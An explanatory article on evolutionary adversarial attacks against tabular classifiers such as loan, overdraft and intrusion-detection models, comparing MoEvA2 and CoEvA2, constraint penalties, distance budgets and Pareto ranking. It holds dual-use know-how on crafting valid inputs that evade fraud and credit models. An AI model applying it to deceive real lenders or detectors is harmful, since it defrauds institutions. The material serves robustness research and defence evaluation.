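# Multi-objective evolutionary search for valid adversarial examples in tabular data

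## What counts as a valid adversarial example in tabular data

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model's prediction becomes wrong. Early research dealt mainly with images, where changing a few pixels can be enough to make a model mislabel a picture. Much of the machine learning in finance, healthcare and network security instead uses tabular data, which has one row for each loan, patient or connection and one column, or feature, for each of its properties. Multi-objective evolutionary search looks for adversarial examples in such tables by keeping a pool of altered copies of a row and improving them round by round. The goal is a copy that gets a wrong prediction, differs little from the original and could exist in the real world. This last requirement hardly arises with images, and it accounts for most of the differences between attacks on tables and attacks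 on images.

### A rejected loan application

A tabular classifier assigns each row to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a lender wants to predict whether an applicant will default. The lender turns the application into a list of numbers, the feature vector x, and the classifier computes a score h(x), which estimates the probability of default. The prediction H(x) is 1 (reject) if h(x) is at least a threshold t, and 0 (accept) otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.56 is rejected, and changing the application so that it scores 0.49 reverses the decision. This notation comes from *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MoEvA2, the best-known evolutionary attack on tabular models.

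For their loan experiments, the authors built a dataset called LCLD from the public records of the lending platform Lending Club. It has 47 input features, with about 915,000 rows for training and 305,000 for testing. Lending Club had granted every loan in it, so "rejected" here means that the model predicts a charge-off, a debt the lender has given up on collecting. About a fifth of the loans were charged off. The neural network they trained was a modest predictor even before it was attacked, with an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

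If each pixel in an image changes only slightly and stays between 0 and 255, the result is still an image of the same thing. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) explains that this is why image researchers usually limit only the distance between the original and the altered picture. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) similarly notes that clipping values to their permitted range is enough for images but not for tables. For example, a hypothetical loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. An attack that changes only the instalment column, lowering it to 300, may well get a better score, but no loan has those terms.

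Attacks designed for images can stray much further from valid data than that. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) trained CatBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to recognise network intrusions. They then attacked 1,000 rows with HopSkipJump, an image attack. The predicted class changed in 81.8% of the rows, but the altered rows had values as high as 247,739 in columns that can hold only 0 or 1. After they discounted rows that lay too far from the original, with an extra penalty for broken category columns, the rate was 0.12%. When they repaired the columns at the end of the attack, it changed 42.9% of the predictions, and the discount did not lower that rate. Because the discount combines distance with validity, 0.12% is not the share of altered rows that are possible. Their check is also lenient, since it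 covers the encoding of categories but leaves relations between features to future work.

### Four kinds of domain constraint

A domain constraint is a rule that every real row satisfies, and a row is valid if it satisfies every domain constraint. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues sorted these constraints into four kinds.

Immutability means that an attacker cannot change certain features. In LCLD, Lending Club controls 19 of the 47 features, so an applicant cannot change them; the rest are mutable. Bounds are the lowest and highest values a feature may take, such as the smallest and largest loan amount. A feature's type is continuous, discrete or categorical. For example, the number of months in a loan's term must be whole, and a categorical feature usually takes up several columns, exactly one of which holds a 1 (a "one-hot" encoding). HopSkipJump broke the one-hot rule in the intrusion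 data.

Relations link several features. For a loan of amount L, at a rate R per month, over T months, the instalment I must equal

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

In the example above, an applicant who asks for 9,000 instead of 10,000 must therefore also have an instalment of 298.93. LCLD has ten relations, seven of them non-linear. CTU-13, a dataset of ordinary and botnet traffic on a university network, has 360 relations across 756 features.

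Simonetto and colleagues wrote such rules in a small formal language with arithmetic, comparisons, set membership, "and" and "or". A formula can also refer to a feature's value in the original row, which is useful in CTU-13, where the attacker can add connections but cannot remove existing ones. Software then converts each formula into a penalty that is zero when the constraint holds and grows with the violation.

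Somebody has to supply the rules, which is a weak point because they can get them wrong. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviews 53 studies. In 14 of them, researchers wrote relations by hand from knowledge of the field, and in five they extracted them from data automatically. An incomplete list lets impossible rows through. A list can also be too strict. For example, the bounds in LCLD are the extreme values in the training data, so a loan slightly larger than any of those would count as invalid, even though a person could apply for one.

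Research published in 2026 accepts this definition in principle but does not always apply it in experiments. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, treats a row with a negative amount or inconsistent loan arithmetic as an invalid record, not a realistic adversarial example. However, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) applied five attacks to phishing and network data without enforcing any rules on the features, and *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) let the attacker alter every feature that the experiment retained. Both papers acknowledge this limitation, but their results are for an attacker with more freedom than a real one is likely to have.

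### What the attacker wants

For an original row x, the attacker looks for a change δ that meets three conditions at once:

- H(x + δ) ≠ H(x): the prediction changes.
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: the distance from the original stays within the perturbation budget ε.
- x + δ ⊨ Ω: the altered row satisfies Ω, the full set of domain constraints.

The same altered row must both fool the model and be valid. Distance is usually Euclidean, measured after rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, two LCLD rows can be at most √47, or about 6.86, apart, and Simonetto and colleagues set the distance budget ε at 0.2 for their main attack on the loans. Switching from one category to another changes two columns by 1 each, a distance of about 1.41, so an attack with a budget of 0.2 can change only the numerical columns.

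One reason to limit the change to a row, even when the result is valid, is that people may check it. In 2024 Simonetto and colleagues pointed to systems in which human operators review cases by hand and could stop an attack that looks odd. But distance is a rough proxy for oddness. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing an applicant's status from "employed" to "unemployed", which alters only one feature but makes the application mean something quite different.

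The budget also compensates for a gap in the formal goal, which requires the prediction to change but not to be wrong. An applicant who borrows 9,000 instead of 10,000 may really be more likely to repay, in which case the new acceptance is correct. Researchers assume that a small change leaves the true label as it was, but only six of the 53 studies in the review explicitly considered whether the altered row keeps its meaning. The review also reports that Kireev and colleagues disagree with this requirement, arguing that the threat is real whenever an adversary gets what they want with a feasible row, even if the true label has changed. That seems right for fraud, but it is harder to accept when an applicant has merely asked for a smaller loan.

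### What the attacker must know

To run MoEvA2, an attacker needs the list of features, how the lender computes them, the domain constraints, and the model's score h(x) for any row the attacker chooses. The attack does not need the model's gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. It therefore works on both neural networks and random forests, which are large collections of decision trees and have no gradient to follow.

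The 2021 paper calls this grey-box access, midway between white-box access, where the attacker sees the whole model, and black-box access, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. These labels are used inconsistently. The paper's general threat model also grants the attacker the model's parameters, which its gradient attack uses and MoEvA2 does not. The 2025 review, which shares four authors with that paper, lists MoEvA2 as a black-box attack that works by queries. In practice, access to the score matters because the search uses it to judge whether a candidate is getting closer. A lender that publishes a risk score provides that access, but one that replies only "accepted" or "rejected" does not.

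### The row and the thing it describes

The lists of numbers, or vectors, discussed so far represent real objects, such as an applicant with an income and debts or a computer that sends packets. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the real objects the problem space and the vectors the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its vector x = φ(z). Going from a vector back to an object is much harder. For software, φ is typically neither invertible nor differentiable, so an attacker who knows which vector would fool the model still doesn't know how to write a program with that vector.

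The paper studied Android malware. An attacker may want to add a particular system call because harmless apps tend to contain it. For the call to work, the app also needs valid parameters and the code that the call depends on. These additions change other features, which the paper calls side-effect features. The changes to these features don't follow a gradient, and they can raise or lower the score.

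Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real object can fool the model only if the feature-space problem, under its constraints, has a solution. Such a solution doesn't guarantee a real attack unless the attacker can also, for every permitted change to the vector, alter the object in a way that produces exactly that change. Images nearly meet this condition, because an attacker can change one pixel without affecting the others. In other domains, the object must meet requirements that constraints on features may not capture: the attacker must be able to make the edit, malware must still function, and the result must look plausible to a human inspector and survive automatic clean-up such as the removal of unused code.

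A valid row is therefore only a candidate for an attack, because an attacker may not be able to produce it in practice. In CTU-13, the features are totals of packets, bytes and durations for each port. Even if a row satisfies all 360 relations, the attacker still has to generate traffic that adds up to those totals while keeping the botnet running. Similarly, a loan row with a slightly higher income can satisfy every formula, but the applicant would have to earn the extra money or forge a payslip.

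Researchers still work with feature vectors, mostly because the same methods can be used across domains, whereas attacks on real objects need transformations designed for one domain. Simonetto and colleagues add that manipulating and checking real objects takes more computation. *CaFA* (2025), which presents a gradient attack with constraints mined from the data, reports that no known technique produces problem-space attacks generically across domains. It also observes that feature-space attacks often fail to correspond to any real object because they leave out data-integrity constraints. Including these constraints removes that cause of failure, but the attacks can still fail for other reasons.

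### Genetic algorithms among tabular attacks

A genetic algorithm is a search procedure modelled loosely on natural selection. It starts with a set of candidate solutions, called the population, and scores each one on how well it meets the goal. It then makes new candidates by combining parts of existing ones (crossover) and changing some values at random (mutation), and keeps the better candidates. Each round is called a generation, and the procedure runs for tens to thousands of generations. In the loan case, each candidate is a version of the same application, perhaps with a different loan amount or income. Because the algorithm only needs to score candidates, it works even if the model has no gradient or the constraints aren't smooth. However, the model has to evaluate a large number of candidates.

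Few researchers have used evolutionary search to attack models of tabular data. Dyrmishi and colleagues searched the literature in February and March 2025 and found 61 distinct attacks. They list 23 that use no gradients, 19 that do, 15 that train a second model to generate the examples, and six hybrids, although these add up to 63. Three attacks use only a genetic algorithm: CoEvA2, written for credit scoring in 2020; MoEvA2; and an attack on intrusion detectors by Alhajjar and colleagues, who also tried particle swarm optimisation, a related population-based method. Three of the hybrids also include a genetic algorithm. Two evolve neural networks that generate the changes, and the third, Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), runs a gradient attack first and then uses MoEvA2 on the rows where that attack failed.

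The review also shows that all kinds of attacks handle the constraints unevenly. Of the 53 studies, 33 accounted for immutable features, 38 for bounds and types (which the review treats as one kind of constraint), and 28 for relations between features. Only 13 accounted for all of them. The intrusion attack by Alhajjar and colleagues was designed to cause misclassification and did not account for the domain constraints, while CoEvA2 included constraints but required hand-tuned weights. Of the three purely genetic attacks, the review classes only MoEvA2 as general rather than specific to finance or network security.

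## The three objectives: wrong prediction, small change, satisfied constraints

MoEvA2 replaces the attacker's three conditions with three numbers, and the search tries to make all of them small. Let x₀ be the original row and x a candidate, meaning an altered copy of it. Simonetto and colleagues define the numbers as:

- g1(x) = h(x), the model's score for the class that the attacker wants to escape.
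- g2(x) = ‖x − x₀‖ₚ, the distance between the candidate and the original.
- g3(x) = the sum of penalty(x, ω) over every domain constraint ω in Ω.

The attack succeeds if it finds a candidate with g1(x) < t, g2(x) ≤ ε and g3(x) = 0. A rejected application with a score of 0.56 starts at g1 = 0.56, g2 = 0 and g3 = 0. Its distance and validity are already optimal, so the search has to move away from the original to lower the score.

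The search keeps lowering g1 even after it passes the threshold t, which helps an attacker who doesn't know t. A lower h(x) makes acceptance more likely wherever the lender has set t. Such an attacker can run the search but can't tell when it has succeeded, so the sensible choice is to submit the lowest-scoring valid candidate within the budget.

Because h(x) is the probability of class 1, this version of g1 only suits rows that start in class 1. All the 2021 experiments used such rows, with class 1 meaning a rejected loan, botnet traffic, malware or a phishing address. An attack on rows that start in the other class would minimise 1 − h(x). In both cases, g1 is the probability of the row's true class.

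### More than two classes

With K classes, the model gives each class k a score h_k(x) and predicts the class with the highest score. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, so g1(x) = h_y(x), where y is the true class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a particular class ŷ, so g1(x) = 1 − h_ŷ(x). The other two objectives stay the same.

The difference matters, for example, to an intruder facing a detector with the classes "normal", "port scan" and "denial of service". If the intruder is scanning ports, being misclassified as "denial of service" doesn't help, because it still raises an alarm. They need the targeted version, with "normal" as ŷ.

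The threshold t does not work for more than two classes. Suppose the true class has a score of 0.40 and the other two have 0.35 and 0.25. The model still predicts the true class, even though its score is below one half. With three classes, a wrong prediction is certain only once the true class's score falls below a third, so the attacker has to check the predicted class directly. The extension to more than two classes has had little testing. All the datasets in the 2021 and 2024 papers have two classes. TabularBench's *Attacks*, part of the documentation for a benchmark and code library that includes MoEvA2, describes the labels that CAA accepts as "only binary for now".

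### From rules to penalties

The constraint language of Simonetto and colleagues has two levels. An expression ψ is a constant c, a feature f, the value xᵢ that a feature had in the original row, or two expressions joined by an arithmetic operation. A constraint ω compares expressions, requires a feature to belong to a set, or joins two other constraints:

ω ::= ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

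ψ ::= c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ⪰ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >, and ⊕ stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Each form of constraint has its own penalty:

| Constraint | Penalty | Example of a violation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) | A packet has 1,600 bytes and the limit is 1,500 | 100 |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ) | An amount that must be above 0 is exactly 0 | τ |
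| a = b | ∣a − b∣ | The instalment is 332.14 and should be 315.54 | 16.6 |
| a ∈ {b₁, …, bₖ} | the smallest ∣a − bᵢ∣ | The term is 40 months and only 36 and 60 exist | 4 |
| ω₁ and ω₂ | the sum of both penalties | The packet above, plus 2 connections too few | 102 |
| ω₁ or ω₂ | the smaller penalty | The term must equal 36 or equal 60, and is 50 | 10 |

τ is a tiny positive number added so that a strict inequality counts as violated when its two sides are equal. For ≥ and >, the two sides swap places. The paper defines no penalty for ≠, but "a < b or a > b" is equivalent and has a penalty of τ when a equals b.

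A penalty is more useful to the search than a "valid" or "invalid" label because it distinguishes small violations from large ones. C-PGD, the gradient attack from the same paper, includes these penalties in its loss function. In MoEvA2, g3 mostly concerns relations between features, since the step that changes candidates already keeps features within their bounds and leaves immutable features unchanged.

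Some rules describe the real object, and others follow from the way the features are computed. *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (Simonetto, 2024), a doctoral thesis written in partnership with the bank BGL BNP Paribas, gives an example of each. A transaction must have a positive amount, and the smallest amount in a transaction history should be lower than the average. If an attack raises the smallest amount to 40 while the average stays at 25, the penalty for breaking the second rule is 15. A strict "lower than" would make some real data invalid, because the smallest amount equals the average when every transaction in a history is the same size.

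The language has no "if … then", but "or" can replace it. According to TabularBench's *Datasets*, the phishing data has seven "if … then" rules, one of which says that if an address contains "http", it must also contain a slash. This is the same as "the number of 'http's is at most 0, or the number of slashes is above 0". For an address with one "http" and no slash, the first half has a penalty of 1 and the second a penalty of τ, so the "or" gives τ, which is almost nothing for a plain violation. Slashes come in whole numbers, so "at least 1" means the same as "above 0", but with that wording the penalty is 1. A checker that forgives very small violations would therefore pass the address under "above 0" and fail it under "at least 1".

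### The instalment rule

For the loan of 10,000 in the previous section, (1 + R)^T is 1.01³⁶, or about 1.43077, so the rule gives

I = 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.43077 / 0.43077 ≈ 332.14

If the search cuts the loan to 9,500 and changes nothing else, the rule requires an instalment of 315.54 and the penalty is about 16.6. A candidate with the same loan and an instalment of 320 is still invalid, but its penalty of about 4.5 shows that it is closer to satisfying the rule. At an instalment of 315.54, the penalty is zero.

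Changing the loan's term shows why it helps to tolerate invalid candidates for a while. A 60-month loan on the same conditions has an instalment of 222.44. If the search changes the term from 36 to 60 and leaves the instalment alone, the penalty rises to 109.7, even though correcting the instalment would make the loan valid. An attack that rejected every invalid candidate would have to change both columns at once. In MoEvA2, an invalid candidate can survive if it does well on the other objectives, and a later change can correct the instalment.

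A penalty does not guarantee that the constraints will be satisfied. If the search ends with no candidate at g3 = 0, the attack on that row has failed. *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2025) proposes TCGE, an algorithm that takes the opposite approach, applying the largest change it can without violating the constraints.

The instalment rule also goes slightly beyond the published language, which has no powers and so cannot express (1 + R)^T directly when the term T is a feature. LCLD allows only two terms, 36 and 60 months, so one could write a separate equation for each, with the multiplication spelled out, and join them with "or". This workaround is clumsy and unnecessary in practice, because TabularBench lets users define additional operations.

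### Adding months to dollars

Suppose a candidate keeps the loan of 10,000 and the instalment of 332.14 but has a term of 48 months. The term is 12 months from the nearest permitted value, and the instalment is 68.8 dollars above the 263.34 it should be for that term. If the constraints contain both rules, these violations add 80.8 to g3. This sum mixes months and dollars, because g3 has no weights to put them on a common scale.

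This affects which invalid candidates look promising but not which rows are valid, because a sum of penalties is zero only if every penalty is zero. For example, a 37-month loan whose instalment is correct for 37 months has a penalty of 1, whereas the 9,500 loan with the old instalment has a penalty of 16.6. Yet the 9,500 loan needs a new value in only one column, while the 37-month loan needs a new term and then a new instalment. In CTU-13, where the features include bytes, packets and durations, violations in bytes could easily outweigh the others.

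The way a rule is written sets its weight, though the person writing it may not realise this. For example, the instalment rule could instead require I divided by the correct instalment to equal 1. Exactly the same loans would satisfy it, but the penalty for the 9,500 loan would be 0.053 instead of 16.6. Penalties could be made comparable by using ratios of this kind or by dividing each penalty by the usual range of its feature.

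Scaling all features to between 0 and 1 before computing the penalties would not solve the problem, because the instalment formula holds only for unscaled amounts. TabularBench's worked example therefore checks the constraints on the dataset's original values. The mixed units affect only g3, because MoEvA2 never adds it to the score or the distance.

### How exact an equality must be

An equality constraint is harder to satisfy than an inequality because it leaves no room for error. If the loan amount has changed and the search picks a new instalment at random from a range of 100 dollars, the chance of landing within a cent of the right value is 1 in 5,000. The penalty makes the task easier than random guessing, because the search can keep the closest attempts and improve on them. But the search still uses up rounds making ever smaller corrections to get within a cent. Some later attacks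 avoid this problem by calculating the constrained column from the others.

Requiring g3 to be exactly 0 would exclude real loans. The exact instalment on the 10,000 loan is 332.1431, but a lender would charge 332.14, which leaves a penalty of 0.003. Software therefore needs a tolerance, below which it treats a violation as zero. In TabularBench, a user can add an optional tolerance to an equality, and the function that checks a whole dataset takes one too. The documentation doesn't recommend a value.

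The exact tolerance hardly matters for the loans. A tolerance of one dollar would let an attacker cut the loan by only about 30 dollars without adjusting the instalment, and a tolerance of 0.01 on the ratio version of the rule would allow a cut of about 100 dollars. Counts are more sensitive. In the malware data that Simonetto and colleagues used, the number of imported functions marked as present must not exceed the recorded total, and a tolerance of 1 would allow a file to exceed it by one. Anyone comparing success rates between studies would need to know the tolerance each study used. CAA, as TabularBench implements it, takes one set of constraints for the attack and another for the final check, so a researcher can search with a loose tolerance and judge the results with a strict one.

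### What counts as a small change

The p in g2 determines how changes to several features are combined. L1 adds the sizes of the changes, L2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and L∞ counts only the largest change. Simonetto and colleagues describe a convention of using L∞ for continuous features, L1 for binary ones and L2 for a mixture. They chose L2 because all four of their datasets are mixed.

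L2 also limits how widely an attacker can spread the changes. With a budget of 0.2, an attacker could move all 28 mutable loan features by 0.2 each under L∞, but by only 0.038 each under L2 if the changes were equal.

L2 is harder to justify for categorical features. In 2024 Simonetto and colleagues justified it as suitable for both numerical and categorical features, and set ε at 0.5 for every dataset. L2 can in principle measure a change of category, but flipping even one yes/no column produces a distance of 1, so this budget rules out any such change, as 0.2 did in the loan experiments.

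For numerical features the problem is the reverse, since a short distance can correspond to a change that any loan officer would notice. Suppose the loans in a dataset range from 0 to 40,000 and the instalments from 0 to 1,600. Cutting the 10,000 loan to 9,500 and correcting the instalment gives an L2 distance of only 0.016. A budget of 0.2 would let the applicant cut the loan to about 3,850, a reduction of more than 60%. For someone borrowing 35,000 on the same terms, the same distance would be a reduction of less than 20%.

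The problem is worse for features with extreme values. If one person in the data earns 10 million, raising another applicant's income from 40,000 to 140,000 changes the scaled income by only 0.01. The scaled distance depends on the highest income in the table, while a loan officer would compare the new income with the applicant's job and payslips.

The size of ε has no firm basis in human perception either. In 2021 Simonetto and colleagues tried several budgets on the loan data and chose 0.2, so that both attacks would succeed often enough to test their defences properly. C-PGD had stopped improving at about 0.1 and MoEvA2 at about 0.2. That choice is reasonable for testing defences, but it doesn't show that people would overlook the changes. Simonetto and colleagues also point out that any attack succeeds with a large enough budget, because the budget eventually includes genuine rows of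 the other class.

The same ε can also be a stricter limit in one table than in another, because the largest possible distance grows with the number of features. That distance is 27.48 in CTU-13, four times as large as in LCLD. For CTU-13, which contains botnet data, the same research group used an ε of 4 in its 2021 experiments and 0.5 in 2024. A success rate on this dataset is hard to interpret without knowing which ε was used.

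Researchers have proposed measures closer to what people notice or what attackers pay, for example by accounting for each feature's importance or the cost of changing it. When Simonetto and colleagues reviewed these proposals in 2024, they found that nobody had compared them with one another or tested them against human judgement, so they kept L2 as the most established option. MoEvA2 would work with any of these measures, because its search only needs a number for each candidate. The version in TabularBench also accepts a function that transforms the rows before it measures the distance. If that function took the logarithm of income, for instance, doubling a salary would add the same distance for a cleaner as for a surgeon.

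## Weighted sums and Pareto ranking: two ways to combine the objectives

A genetic algorithm repeatedly chooses which of two candidates to keep. With three objectives, the choice is often unclear because one candidate may have a lower score and the other a smaller change. A weighted sum multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results, giving each candidate a single number. Pareto ranking keeps the objectives separate and counts one candidate as better than another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The University of Luxembourg group that developed MoEvA2 first used a weighted sum, in an attack on a bank's model.

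### The overdraft model at BGL BNP Paribas

In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) attacked a model that the bank BGL BNP Paribas had built to handle overdraft requests. A request arises when a payment would take a customer's balance below zero. The model approves the request or recommends rejection, and bank staff review only the recommended rejections. If the model wrongly approves a request, the bank finds out when the customer fails to repay.

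The model was a random forest of 500 trees, each up to eight levels deep. It had 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.88 on 125,000 test requests. An attacker could change 16 of each request's 46 features. A confidentiality agreement prevented the researchers from publishing the real features, but they gave substitutes of similar complexity, such as a debt rate that must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income and a risk level that must be a whole number from 1 to 10.

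The researchers began with three attacks that ignore constraints. The first, by Papernot and colleagues, was written for single decision trees and alters a row until the tree's decision changes. The researchers applied it to one tree after another until the forest's prediction changed. The other two, PGD and CW2, need gradients, which a random forest doesn't have. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to imitate the forest and attacked the network, assuming that rows that fooled it would also fool the forest. PGD changed 17.3% of the predictions, the Papernot attack 74.9% and CW2 80%, but none of the altered rows was valid.

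The Papernot attack still failed after the researchers added constraints to it. The modified version left immutable features alone, enforced bounds and tried to update features that depend on others. On a sample of 4,000 requests, it produced valid rows for 0.2% and wrong predictions for 25.9%, but no row achieved both. The researchers also tried an attack by Kantchelian and colleagues, which uses a logic solver for the whole problem and could in theory include the constraints. They ran it on another credit dataset, with half as many features and simple constraints, and after 20 hours it had not found a single valid adversarial example.

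### Four objectives in one number

CoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of 40 and runs for 10,000 generations. It starts by giving the 16 mutable features random values within their bounds. In each generation it compares candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the lower value of

fitness(x) = 2·f1(x) + 1·f2(x) + 100·f3(x) + 1,000·f4(x)

Here f1, f2 and f4 correspond closely to MoEvA2's score, distance and constraint penalty, except that f4 averages the penalties instead of adding them. The remaining objective, f3, is 1 divided by the overdraft amount, because a fraudster wants as much money as possible.

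The researchers set the weights according to the bank's requirements and experience. Constraints have the largest weight because an invalid request is useless. The overdraft amount comes next because it is what the bank stands to lose. Distance has the smallest weight because it only ranks candidates that have already succeeded.

The weights determine how much a change in one objective offsets a change in another. For example, lowering the model's score from 0.56 to 0.49 improves the fitness by 0.14, and an average penalty of just 0.00014 cancels that gain. The trade-off for the overdraft amount is harder to work out because the paper describes this objective as normalised but doesn't explain how. If the amount is in currency units, raising it from 1,000 to 100 million improves the fitness by only 0.1. If the software first divides the amount by a maximum of 100 million, the same rise improves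 the fitness by almost 10 million, which would far outweigh the constraint penalties. Readers therefore can't infer much from the weight of 100 about how hard the search pushed for larger overdrafts.

### Removing one objective at a time

Ghamizi and colleagues ran CoEvA2 once on each of 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected. The attack succeeded if it produced a valid request for more than 1,000 currency units and the model approved it. They also ran versions with fewer objectives on the same requests. Each figure below is the share of the 4,000 requests for which the attack succeeded.

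| Objectives | Valid | Approved by the model | Valid and approved | Valid, approved and above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints only | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |
| All except distance | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| All except overdraft amount | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |
| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |

The full version succeeded on 8.45% of the requests (338, given as 341 elsewhere in the paper). The researchers report more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples, about 40 per successful request, which matches the population size. Because these are variants of a few hundred requests, they reveal far fewer than 13,000 separate weaknesses.

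Oddly, the search never satisfied the constraints when they were its only objective. Some candidates ended up more than 1,000 away from the original, on whatever scale the researchers used. They suspected that the search is unlikely to find other valid rows unless it stays close to the original, which is valid. The version with every objective except distance also produced no valid rows, which supports this explanation. So besides hiding the change from human reviewers, the distance objective keeps the search in a region where valid rows are easier to find, at least when the algorithm starts from random values, as CoEvA2 does.

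The overdraft objective is less clearly useful. Including it cut the share of requests with valid rows from 100% to 58.9%, even though the constraints had ten times its weight. It also cut the share with a valid row that the model approved from 18.79% to 17.2%, so an attacker who only wants a rejected payment to go through would do slightly better without it. The zero in the last column for the version without this objective follows from the definition of success, because nothing in that version rewarded a larger amount.

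CoEvA2 had no perturbation budget, so a successful attack could change a request drastically. On the requests where the attack worked, the overdraft amount climbed within 200 generations to 100 million currency units, the most the system allowed. A request of that size would be easy to notice, even if it satisfied every formula. The distance fluctuated around 0.9, but this can't be compared with a budget such as the 0.2 used for MoEvA2 on loans, because the distances were apparently measured on a different scale. Two rows with 46 features scaled from 0 to 1 are at most 6.78 apart, but the average distance for the original Papernot attack was 10.64. The 8.45% is therefore weak evidence of how CoEvA2 would perform under the conditions of the later MoEvA2 experiments.

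### Pareto dominance and fronts

Pareto ranking needs no exchange rates. A candidate x dominates a candidate y if

gᵢ(x) ≤ gᵢ(y) for every objective i, and gᵢ(x) < gᵢ(y) for at least one.

The first front contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. The algorithm sets these aside, applies the same test to the rest to find the second front, and repeats until every candidate belongs to a front.

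Suppose a search has five versions of a rejected loan application, including the original. The threshold t is 0.5 and the budget ε is 0.2. The last column shows the weighted sum 2·g1 + g2 + 1,000·g3, which applies CoEvA2's weights to MoEvA2's three objectives.

| Candidate | g1 (score) | g2 (distance) | g3 (penalty) | Result | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | Still rejected | 1.44 |
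| A | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | Succeeds | 0.95 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.02 | Invalid | 20.85 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.01 | Invalid | 11.08 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | Over the budget | 0.90 |

A dominates C because A has a lower score, a smaller distance and a smaller penalty. No other candidate is dominated. B has a lower score than A at the same distance, but it breaks a constraint. D has the lowest score but the largest distance. The original has the highest score, but its distance is zero. The first front therefore contains the original, A, B and D, and the second contains only C.

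The weighted sum ranks D first, although D exceeds the budget. D's score is 0.10 lower than A's, which at a weight of 2 lowers the sum by 0.20, while D's extra distance adds only 0.15. A search that kept only the candidate with the lowest sum would discard the one that succeeded.

Different weights would fix this. With equal weights on score and distance, A has a sum of 0.55 and D has 0.60. Among the three valid candidates, A ranks first whenever the weight on the score is between about 0.47 and 1.5 times the weight on the distance. Below that range the original ranks first, and above it D does. The attacker would have to find this range before knowing which candidates the search will produce, and the range could be different for the next loan.

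Pareto ranking doesn't pick out A either. It gives A the same rank as three failures, because dominance doesn't depend on t or ε. Its only advantage here is that A survives if there is room for the whole first front.

### The case for Pareto ranking

The argument for Pareto ranking starts from the difficulty of choosing weights. Simonetto and colleagues present MoEvA2 as better than CoEvA2 in this respect because it needs neither tuned weights nor a domain expert to suggest them. There is good evidence from engineering that the choice of weights matters. In *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, Deb (1998) used a genetic algorithm to search for the cheapest design for a welded beam with four dimensions and five constraints. He added the constraint violations, multiplied by a single weight, to the cost and ran the search 50 times for each weight. With a weight of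 1, 13 runs failed to find any design that met the constraints, and only three came within 10% of the best-known cost. With larger weights, every run found an acceptable design, but the best one usually cost over 50% more than the best known because the search had settled on the first acceptable designs it found.

Not every problem needs elaborate tuning. Deb also reports that Michalewicz and Schoenauer compared several ways of adjusting penalties during a search and recommended fixed ones. The more sophisticated methods did well on some problems and badly on others. Penalties are also still used in attacks on image models. For example, *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) proposes a penalty-driven evolutionary search for universal perturbations, which are single changes meant to fool a classifier on many images. MoEvA2 doesn't entirely avoid the problem either, because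 its g3 still adds up penalties in different units.

A weighted sum also can't rank some good candidates first, whatever the weights. Suppose that D's score were 0.05 instead of 0.30. The weight on the score would have to be more than 0.47 times the weight on the distance for A to beat the original, but less than 0.43 times for A to beat D. No weights meet both conditions, so either the unchanged loan or D, which is over the budget, would always have a lower sum than A. Pareto ranking would still put A in the first front.

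This happens where the trade-off between objectives is concave, meaning that a compromise is worse than a straight line between two extremes would suggest. Fonseca and Fleming (1995) considered concavity and the scaling of objectives in their review of evolutionary methods for several objectives. Concavity is a plausible problem for attacks on tabular data because a model's score may barely change for small alterations and then drop suddenly, especially with decision trees, whose output changes in steps. But a weighted sum doesn't have to use the plain distance. An attacker who knows the budget could penalize only the part of the distance above ε, which would put A ahead of D if the weight on that penalty were large enough.

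The two methods also treat nearly successful candidates differently. B is slightly invalid, but its score is lower than A's at the same distance. If a tiny correction made B valid, it might become the best of the five. The weighted sum ranks B last, even behind C, which A beats on every objective. Pareto ranking keeps B in the first front, where it can contribute its feature values to new candidates. The benefit depends on how easily the search can repair B, which can't be determined from a penalty of 0.02.

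If this reasoning is right, Pareto ranking should find valid adversarial examples for more rows, or at least need less preparation. There is little direct evidence for this. Ghamizi and colleagues released online a version of their attack that uses NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm based on Pareto fronts, and another that searches for better weights automatically. They report that both improved only slightly on the weights suggested by the bank's expert, and they hadn't expected a major difference because the constraints depend so much on one another. They called the NSGA-II version MoEvA2, a name now used for an attack that came a year later.

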